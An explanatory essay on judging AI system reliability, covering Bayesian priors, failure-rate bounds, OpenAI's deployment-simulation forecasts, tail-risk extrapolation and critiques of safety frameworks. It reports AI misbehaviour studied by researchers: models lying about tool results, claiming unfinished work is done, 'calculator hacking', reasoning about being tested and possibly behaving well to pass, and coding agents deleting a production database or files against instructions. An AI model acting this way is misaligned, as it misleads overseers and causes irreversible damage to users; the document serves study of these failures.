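# Judging whether an AI system is reliable: estimates made before deployment and inference from its track record

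## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system's reliability

An AI system is reliable if it seldom fails at the work people give it under specified conditions. People cannot observe reliability directly, so they estimate it from two kinds of evidence. Before a system goes into use, its developers and buyers can test it, look at how similar systems have behaved, and reason about how it was trained. The judgement they reach is an *ex ante estimate*. Once in use, the system builds up a *track record*, which consists of the outcomes people have observed and the amount of use that produced them.

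Either kind of evidence may be enough for small decisions. It is harder to decide whether to let an AI system do more with less checking, because usually the estimate made before deployment is uncertain and the track record is short.

### Agents, failures and exposure

Many of those cases involve agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "agent" and uses the word for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's *autonomy* is how much it may do without a person approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the low end to observer at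 the high end.

A *failure* is any outcome that somebody has decided to count as one, and the decision matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises ordinary success rates for lumping harmless formatting errors together with deleted files. One of its examples of a serious failure is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action, as well as wrong results. By its definition, an agent behaves reliably if it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

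*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as tasks for a coding agent, conversations for a chatbot, or miles for a driverless car. Dividing the number of failures by exposure gives a failure rate. Pan and colleagues illustrate why this matters with 479 "disengagements", occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The four companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

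*Reliability* is a low probability of failure per unit of exposure under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses a similar engineering definition from an international standard: performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The conditions matter as much as the probability, because an agent may be reliable at fixing bugs in a test copy of a codebase but unreliable on the live one.

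Whether a person checks the work is one of those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference that review makes in audits of patient records. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But for the combination of model and human reviewer to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's wrong answers were easier to pick out for review, a difference that could not be seen from accuracy without review.

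### Reliability and trust

Trust is a person's judgement of a system's reliability, which is a property of the system itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, describes trust as a psychological state of the user, a willingness to delegate and accept vulnerability, and distinguishes it from the properties that make a system worth trusting. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people overtrust when they place confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and undertrust when they reject one that is safe and reliable. Their trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can and cannot do.

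People's trust in a system depends partly on factors that have little to do with the system. *Trust in automation*, a review of 127 studies, distinguishes dispositional trust, a person's general readiness to rely on machines, from situational trust, which varies with the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience. Learned trust is an everyday form of inference from a track record. Anthropic observed something like it among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. It is harder to tell whether their trust was calibrated,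 since an approval rate doesn't measure how often the agent deserved approval.

### A coding agent with a clean record

A hypothetical firm uses a coding agent, and an engineer reviews each task before the result takes effect. The agent has completed 2,000 tasks this way with no serious failure. A serious failure is one that costs the firm $20,000, perhaps something like the case in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, in which Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work. The firm has 50,000 tasks a year for the agent and is considering dropping the review.

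Review costs $2 a task and a serious failure costs $20,000, so the break-even rate is one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. At 50,000 tasks a year, review costs $100,000, the same as five serious failures. Dropping review saves money only if the agent, working alone, would fail seriously less than once in 10,000 tasks.

The calculation assumes that engineers catch every serious failure. If they caught only half, review would be worth half as much and the break-even rate would rise to 1 in 5,000. A record of "no serious failure" could also include failures that engineers stopped. If an engineer stops the agent from wiping a database, the agent would still have caused the damage on its own, and nobody will be there to step in after the firm drops review. So suppose for now that the record is clean in the strict sense, meaning that no serious failure got past the engineers and they never had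 to stop one.

By itself, a record like that doesn't justify dropping review. An agent that failed at exactly the break-even rate would get through 2,000 tasks without a serious failure about 82% of the time, and the record is far too short to put a confidence bound as low as 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The firm needs other information, and it can use what it knew about the agent beforehand.

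### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief with new evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent is either sound or flawed. A sound agent fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks, which is a tenth of the break-even rate. A flawed agent fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks, which is ten times the break-even rate.

The firm starts with a *prior confidence*, the probability it assigns to its agent being flawed before it considers the agent's track record. A natural starting point is a *base rate*, which is how common a property is in the group the case belongs to. If five of the last ten coding agents the firm tried were flawed, the base rate is 50%, and the firm can adjust that figure for anything it knows about this agent.

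Next the firm calculates the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the record under each hypothesis. A sound agent completes a single task without serious failure with probability 0.99999. If the tasks are independent, it does so for all 2,000 with probability 0.99999 to the power 2,000, or about 98%. A flawed agent, whose probability for a single task is 0.999, would still produce a clean record with probability 0.999 to the power 2,000, or about 13.5%.

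Bayes' rule weights each likelihood by its prior. Reading the vertical bar as "given", it runs:

P(flawed | record) = P(record | flawed) × P(flawed) ÷ P(record)

P(record), the overall chance of a clean record, is the sum of the chances of the two ways it could come about: P(record | flawed) × P(flawed) + P(record | sound) × P(sound). With a 50% prior, the numerator is 0.135 × 0.5, or about 0.068, and P(record) is about 0.558. Dividing gives 12%, the *posterior confidence*, which is the probability the firm should give to the same claim after taking the record into account. With a 90% prior, the same steps give 55%.

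The ratio of the two likelihoods is about 1 to 7, so 2,000 clean tasks divide the odds that the agent is flawed by about seven, whatever they were before. Even odds become 1 to 7, while odds of 9 to 1 become roughly 5 to 4, so in that case the agent is still more likely flawed than not.

To compare these results with the break-even rate, the firm can average the two failure rates, weighting each by its posterior probability.

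| Prior that the agent is flawed | Posterior after 2,000 clean tasks | Expected serious failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 55% | 5.6 |

With a break-even rate of 1 per 10,000, a firm should keep reviewing if its prior was above about 42%. The case for reviewing is therefore narrow for a firm that began at 50% and fairly clear for one that began at 90%, while a firm that began at 10% would save money by stopping. Two firms with priors on opposite sides of 42% could reasonably make different decisions even if they agreed about every entry in the log.

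### Where the prior and the likelihood come from

In this calculation, the estimate made before deployment provides the prior, and the track record provides the likelihood. Assessors of critical software already work in this order. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes an assessor who forms initial beliefs from evidence that predates operational testing, then refines them as the software performs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what goes into an estimate before deployment at an AI company. Its discussion of sabotage by the company's own models starts from "prior expectations", including experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, then turns to findings from pre-deployment tests.

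In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero propose that two forms of trust in AI correspond to the two main schools of statistics. In their example, an image classifier that has done well in tests labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf. Someone who knows only the test results accepts the label, but a dog trainer who knows the same results rejects it, while still agreeing that the classifier is good overall. The three argue that trust based on test results alone corresponds to frequentist inference, which works from how often outcomes occur over many trials, while trust that also draws on background beliefs corresponds to Bayesian inference.

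A frequentist would note that a flawed coding agent would produce a record this clean 13.5% of the time, which is too often for the firm to rule out a flaw by the customary 5% standard. A Bayesian would also ask how likely the agent was to be flawed before the test. The parallel is a bit loose, since the trainer's background beliefs concern one picture and the firm's prior concerns a long-run failure rate. But it does explain how two people can read the same test report and disagree without either making a mistake.

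Both sides of the calculation can be wrong, however. The likelihoods above depend on the assumptions that somebody would have noticed any serious failure, that the next 50,000 tasks will resemble the first 2,000, and that the agent will not change, but Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired once the model, its data or its tools change. Even an accurate log can mislead if it leaves out detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures but not their types. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such data cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

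The prior can be wrong for different reasons. The ten earlier agents behind a 50% base rate may have run on older models, or the tests may have been easier than the firm's real work. NIST warns that a developer and a deployer may perceive the same system differently, so a firm that uses the developer's estimate may be using an estimate of something slightly different from what it needs to know. A short track record does little to correct these errors, because dividing the odds by seven leaves much of a bad initial estimate in place.

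The choice of hypotheses is also a prior judgement, and probably the easiest one to overlook. An agent that fails seriously once in 5,000 tasks is neither sound nor flawed as defined above. It fails at twice the break-even rate, so the firm should keep reviewing its work, but it has about a two in three chance of completing 2,000 tasks without a serious failure. A firm that considers only the two original hypotheses in effect gives this failure rate a prior probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

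## Estimating reliability before deployment

The hypothetical firm based its 50% prior on the last ten coding agents it had tried. A developer about to release a model usually has more evidence. The developer can test the model, look for prompts that make it misbehave, compare it with its predecessors, argue from its design and safeguards, and ask experts. But none of these methods directly measures how often the model will fail in use, which people need to know when deciding about its autonomy.

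### From evidence to a failure rate

A system's failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and how often the system fails in it:

failure rate in use = sum, over all kinds of situation, of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

A targeted test estimates only how often a model fails on the kind of prompt being tested, not how often users send such prompts. Suppose a model fails on 5% of one kind of hard prompt. If 1 in 1,000 user prompts is of that kind, they contribute 5 failures per 100,000 prompts. An evaluator who doesn't know how common these prompts are can infer very little from the 5% about how often the model will fail in use.

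Adversarial prompts widen the gap between test results and behavior in use, because testers choose prompts that are likely to make models fail. The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models include results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares those results with what happened in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but only about 63 in every 100,000 of its ordinary replies contained harassment, a rate more than 300 times lower. If testers know both the test score and the rate in use for several earlier models, they can fit a line through those pairs and use it to estimate a new model's rate from its test score.

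One simple way to estimate a new model's reliability from a similar system is to assume that it will fail as often as its predecessor did, which means using a base rate drawn from only one model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, often built on test results, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A small safety case for the firm's coding agent might consist of three claims: the agent has no password for the live database, it could not obtain one without setting off an alarm, and somebody would respond to the alarm in time. If the firm is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it should be about 86% sure of the whole argument. Suppose the agent fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks if the argument holds and once in 1,000 if it doesn't. The expected rate is then about 1.5 per 10,000,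 which is above the firm's break-even rate of 1 per 10,000, so the argument is too weak to justify dropping review even though each claim looks convincing.

Experts judge whatever the other methods leave out, such as how closely the new model resembles the old one, or whether the safety case omits a way the system could fail. They can disagree enormously, as NASA's engineers and managers did about the Space Shuttle's reliability. Their judgement is also hard to check unless they give a number before they see the outcome.

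### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested *deployment simulation*, a method that uses prompts from ordinary use to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model, such as GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and have the candidate model, such as GPT-5.4, write the next reply. A grader, which is another model with fixed instructions, labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that get a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

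Because the sample is random, each kind of situation appears in it about as often as in real use, so nobody has to guess how common each kind is. But the method assumes that people will bring the new model roughly the same requests as they brought the old one.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, all within two weeks in March, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and Codex, its coding agent.

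The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine cover conduct such as inventing facts, claiming unfinished work is finished, misreporting what a tool returned, and reasoning aloud about being in a test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but only the first set was made before the model's release. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed revised predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised predictions could not have been tuned to fit the results, but OpenAI did not have these predictions when it decided to release the model. The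 6 March predictions did not significantly beat either of the study's two baselines.

One baseline used the Challenging Prompts. For each category, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the test scores and production rates of three earlier models, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a rate. They could do this for only nine categories, all harmful content. The other baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

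### How the forecasts did

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts on three successive releases, two of them in retrospect, for behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. In the categories where both methods applied, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that the Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model tested scored zero, so the scores could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, simulation still did better, but the gap was much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

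Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulated GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
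| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The study scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. In 11 of 20 categories, it scored better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so it had no overall advantage over that assumption.

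A few categories dominate that average. Simulation was much more accurate than the baseline for lying about tools, but much less accurate for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Excluding just fabricated facts would have made the average favour simulation. The registered version of the comparison did favour it, partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse. The researchers found and corrected the error after they saw the outcomes.

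Simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Some of this contrast comes from the split itself, because the old rate is necessarily off by at least 1.5-fold wherever the rate changed that much. A developer also cannot tell in advance which categories those will be.

A predecessor's record predicts a new model's behavior well until something changes, but it gives no warning of the change because the forecast is the same either way. Simulation is noisier but responds to the new model. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that the old rate could not have predicted. A developer with both estimates could treat a large disagreement between them as a reason to read the replies before release.

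The simulated response can also be wrong. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any remaining difference comes from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from this environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the software they used to generate replies and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but confirming it will take another release.

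OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the releases studied, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7 per 100,000. That is easily accurate enough for a firm whose estimate is ten times better or worse than break-even, but a 21-fold error could reverse its decision.

### Uses that the sample leaves out

A hand-written test covers only the problems its designers thought of. Simulation covers more because users supply the situations, and it can turn up misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated replies would have caught it before release. They checked this afterwards, on one fairly common behaviour, so the result is little evidence that such a search would catch subtler ones.

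Past conversations, however, cover only what people already do. If a new model can run for hours or control new software, users will give it work that no past conversation contains. Even familiar agent tasks are hard to reproduce, because a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

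OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees and gave this model extra help, including the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. A second model was then shown a real continuation by GPT-5.4 and a simulated one by GPT-5.5, the candidate model, and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is close to guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can look realistic and still get the rates wrong. The researchers compared simulated rates with real ones only for GPT-5.4, which was already in use, and forecasting a new agent's failures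 is a harder test.

Outside researchers face a wider gap because they cannot see a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applied the same method to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT. But for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work in which those failures occur.

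The hypothetical firm is better placed than an outside researcher. If its supplier releases a new version of the agent, the firm can replay its 2,000 reviewed tasks in an isolated copy of its systems, which tests the agent on the right mix of work. But 2,000 tasks are too few, since an agent that fails at the break-even rate would produce only 0.2 serious failures among them, on average.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

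A test also misleads if the model behaves differently because it is a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its reasoning about whether it is. Suppose a model recognises a share *w* of its tests. Then:

measured failure rate = *w* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *w*) × (rate when unaware)

In ordinary use, the unaware rate is mostly the one that matters. If the two rates are equal, awareness does not distort the test result. If they differ, the test becomes less informative about the unaware rate as *w* rises, and at *w* = 1 it gives no information about it.

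Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to tell tests from ordinary use. This detector labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Those numbers show that traditional tests look different from real use, but not that the model noticed this while taking them. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It did just as well on a mathematics competition, where recognising the test is probably harmless.

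The other two measures address the worry more directly, because they are based on the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more broadly about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, which the researchers call *metagaming*, in 62% and 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures.

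The risk is greatest for the failures that developers most want to rule out. People seldom encounter sabotage or deception in ordinary chats, so testers have to invent scenarios for them, and those scenarios prompted most of the reasoning about being tested. A model could even deliberately behave well in them to pass. Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test, but those conversations seldom put the model in a situation where it could do serious harm.

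### Failures too rare for the sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large, realistic sample will probably contain none. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Testing a model with one reply per request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

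Each request therefore has a probability of producing a failure, even if no failure has occurred yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's *elicitation probability*, *p*. They measure *p* for a modest number of requests, see how quickly the highest values grow as the sample gets larger, and extend the trend to the number of requests expected in use. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample.

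The method first converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. It then takes the ten highest scores and, for each one, estimates *S*(ψ), the fraction of all requests that would score higher. For many distributions the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line at the top end:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

A standard regression gives *a* and *b*. To forecast the riskiest request out of *n*, the researchers find the score that one request in *n* exceeds by setting *S*(ψ) to 1/*n*, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*. They then convert this score back into a probability.

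An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. In powers of ten, those are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of requests grew tenfold. On a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
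|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

In this example, the developer would probably have seen no failures in testing, yet it should expect at least one of a million users to send a request that fails about one time in 15. A deployment can also be risky when every request is very unlikely to fail. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

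The forecast depends on some strong assumptions. Requests in testing and in use must come from the same distribution. The line must stay straight far beyond the last measured point, although for several common distributions it bends. The test sample must also include the kinds of request that carry the most risk, a condition Schwarzer and Niekum draw attention to. If one rare kind of request is much more dangerous than the rest and the sample contains none of it, the line describes only the safer requests.

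Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

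### Later tests of the extrapolation

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of replies to a single request, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues measured harmful replies in general by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives such replies more often, then correcting for the alteration. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

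They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, shuffled at random, so nearly every "unseen" request was a rewording of one in the sample. The larger group was also only a little over twice the size of the smaller, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated to groups up to several hundred times larger. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a developer cannot assume that a request is safe because it has tested a similar one.

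Schwarzer and Niekum report the most discouraging result. They scored real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic" by the probability that the model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

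Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only a third of the time, while Schwarzer and Niekum saw them for every model. The reason is unclear, but one plausible explanation is that the prompts differed in variety. In the misuse experiments, a model wrote all the requests about a given substance from the same instruction, so a small sample may have represented the rest quite well. Real users' prompts are more varied, and a small sample can easily miss a dangerous kind. If this explanation is right, the method is weakest under the conditions in which a developer would use it. However, the offensive-word test is narrow, and a different measure of risk might have a more regular tail.

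Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line that a small sample predicts. In a game where users try to extract a password, training small models this way cut the squared forecasting error about 60-fold. The worst-case risk also fell. The method still needs validation on frontier-scale models.

Small samples can make any estimate of this kind wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied a related quantity, the tail index, which describes how slowly values become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts, a slight disturbance to a model's input seemed to raise the index for toxic replies by 0.28, a large effect. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a standard check of statistical fit. Zhou did not test the method of Jones and colleagues, but a line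 through ten points deserves the same suspicion, and a developer could at least redraw it with several different samples to see how much it moves.

### Do safety frameworks claim too much?

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that explain how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews five of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge, but most of their criticism does not depend on that view.

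Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies' frameworks treat test results as facts about the model. When testers fail to find a dangerous ability, they show only that they did not bring it out, and a later user might. Collman and colleagues insert the missing qualifications into the companies' own sentences, so that safeguards apply to models that "{we assess to} pose risks of severe harm". They also object that the companies list the risks they can foresee instead of estimating the total risk, and that no framework specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable or provides a process for assigning probabilities. They point out that NASA and mature industries publish such numbers.

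If a developer reports that its model passed a test for a dangerous ability, but not how often the test misses that ability, readers can't tell how much the result should reassure them. Suppose the developer thought before the test that there was a 20% chance the model had the ability, and suppose a model without the ability always passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers that probability to about 1% if the test misses the ability 5% of the time, but only to about 11% if it misses the ability half the time.

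Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July concedes some of the essay's points, though it does not answer the essay directly. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that it cannot guarantee results when the technology may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In place of fixed levels, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, which in practice means a safety case. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports that assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, and it aims to have outside experts review them.

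This partly answers the criticism, particularly the demand for an overall assessment. How strong an argument has to be is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide. One could defend the reluctance to give numbers by arguing that a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe would be a guess. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, because others could then criticise it and the developer could update it. OpenAI's forecasts partly support this view, since publishing the numbers allowed the researchers to find a 21-fold error and look for its cause. However, they could find the error because calculator hacking happened often enough to count, and a developer can't check an estimate this way for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

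## Estimating reliability from a record of outcomes

When a record contains no failures, the observed failure rate is not much use, because it is zero whether the agent has done ten tasks or ten million. The hypothetical firm's coding agent has completed 2,000 tasks without a serious failure, and the firm needs to know how high the true failure rate could be without making that record surprising.

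### The rule of three

If the agent fails seriously with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of a clean record over *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the customary 5% standard, the upper bound on *p* is the value that solves:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

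*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. For 2,000 clean tasks, it gives an upper bound of 0.15%, or about one serious failure in 670 tasks. At that rate, an agent would fail seriously 75 times in the firm's 50,000 tasks a year, costing the firm $1.5 million, compared with $100,000 for review.

Here, "95% confidence" means only that a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* explains (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. The firm could calculate that probability only with a prior.

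The firm needs about 30,000 clean tasks to bring the bound down to the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000. It has 28,000 to go, which would take roughly seven months and cost $56,000 in review. It can afford that, but even a good agent may not produce a clean record that long. An agent that fails at half the break-even rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 tasks has only a 74% chance.

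A record that includes a failure is still useful, but the test must be longer to show the same reliability. The method is still to find the failure rate at which so few failures would occur only 5% of the time.

| Serious failures in *n* tasks | 95% upper bound on the rate | Tasks needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
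| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170,000 |

The firm should choose the length of the test in advance. If it extends the test after every failure, a bad agent gets several chances to pass, and the probability that it passes rises above 5%.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, had a different formula for estimating the chance that the next trial fails. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it is:

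(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For the coding agent this is 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, a third of the rule-of-three figure. At that rate the firm should expect 25 serious failures in 50,000 tasks.

Laplace's rule comes from Bayes' rule with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first task. Its estimate is the average failure rate after updating on the record. This equals the share of failures in the log after adding two imaginary tasks, one success and one failure.

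The two figures differ because one is an average and the other is a limit. A firm needs the average to budget for failures, and the limit to know how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The difference has little to do with the choice between frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Zhao and colleagues compared the two for self-driving cars with no fatal crashes and found that a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires almost exactly the same mileage as the frequentist one. So a Bayesian with a flat prior would also put the coding agent's 95% limit at 0.15%.

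A flat prior is a strange starting point for a coding agent, though, because it implies only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent is better than break-even. After 2,000 tasks without a failure, that chance is still only 18%. The firm that started with a 50% chance that its agent was sound arrived at 1.3 expected failures per 10,000 tasks, about a quarter of Laplace's figure.

After *n* clean trials, the flat prior gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will all be clean. For a system with 2,000 clean tasks, that is about 50% for the next 2,000 tasks and about 4% for the next 50,000.

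### What the calculation assumes

Both formulas treat the tasks as repeated trials of one unchanging thing. This requires five assumptions, any of which may be false for a real log.

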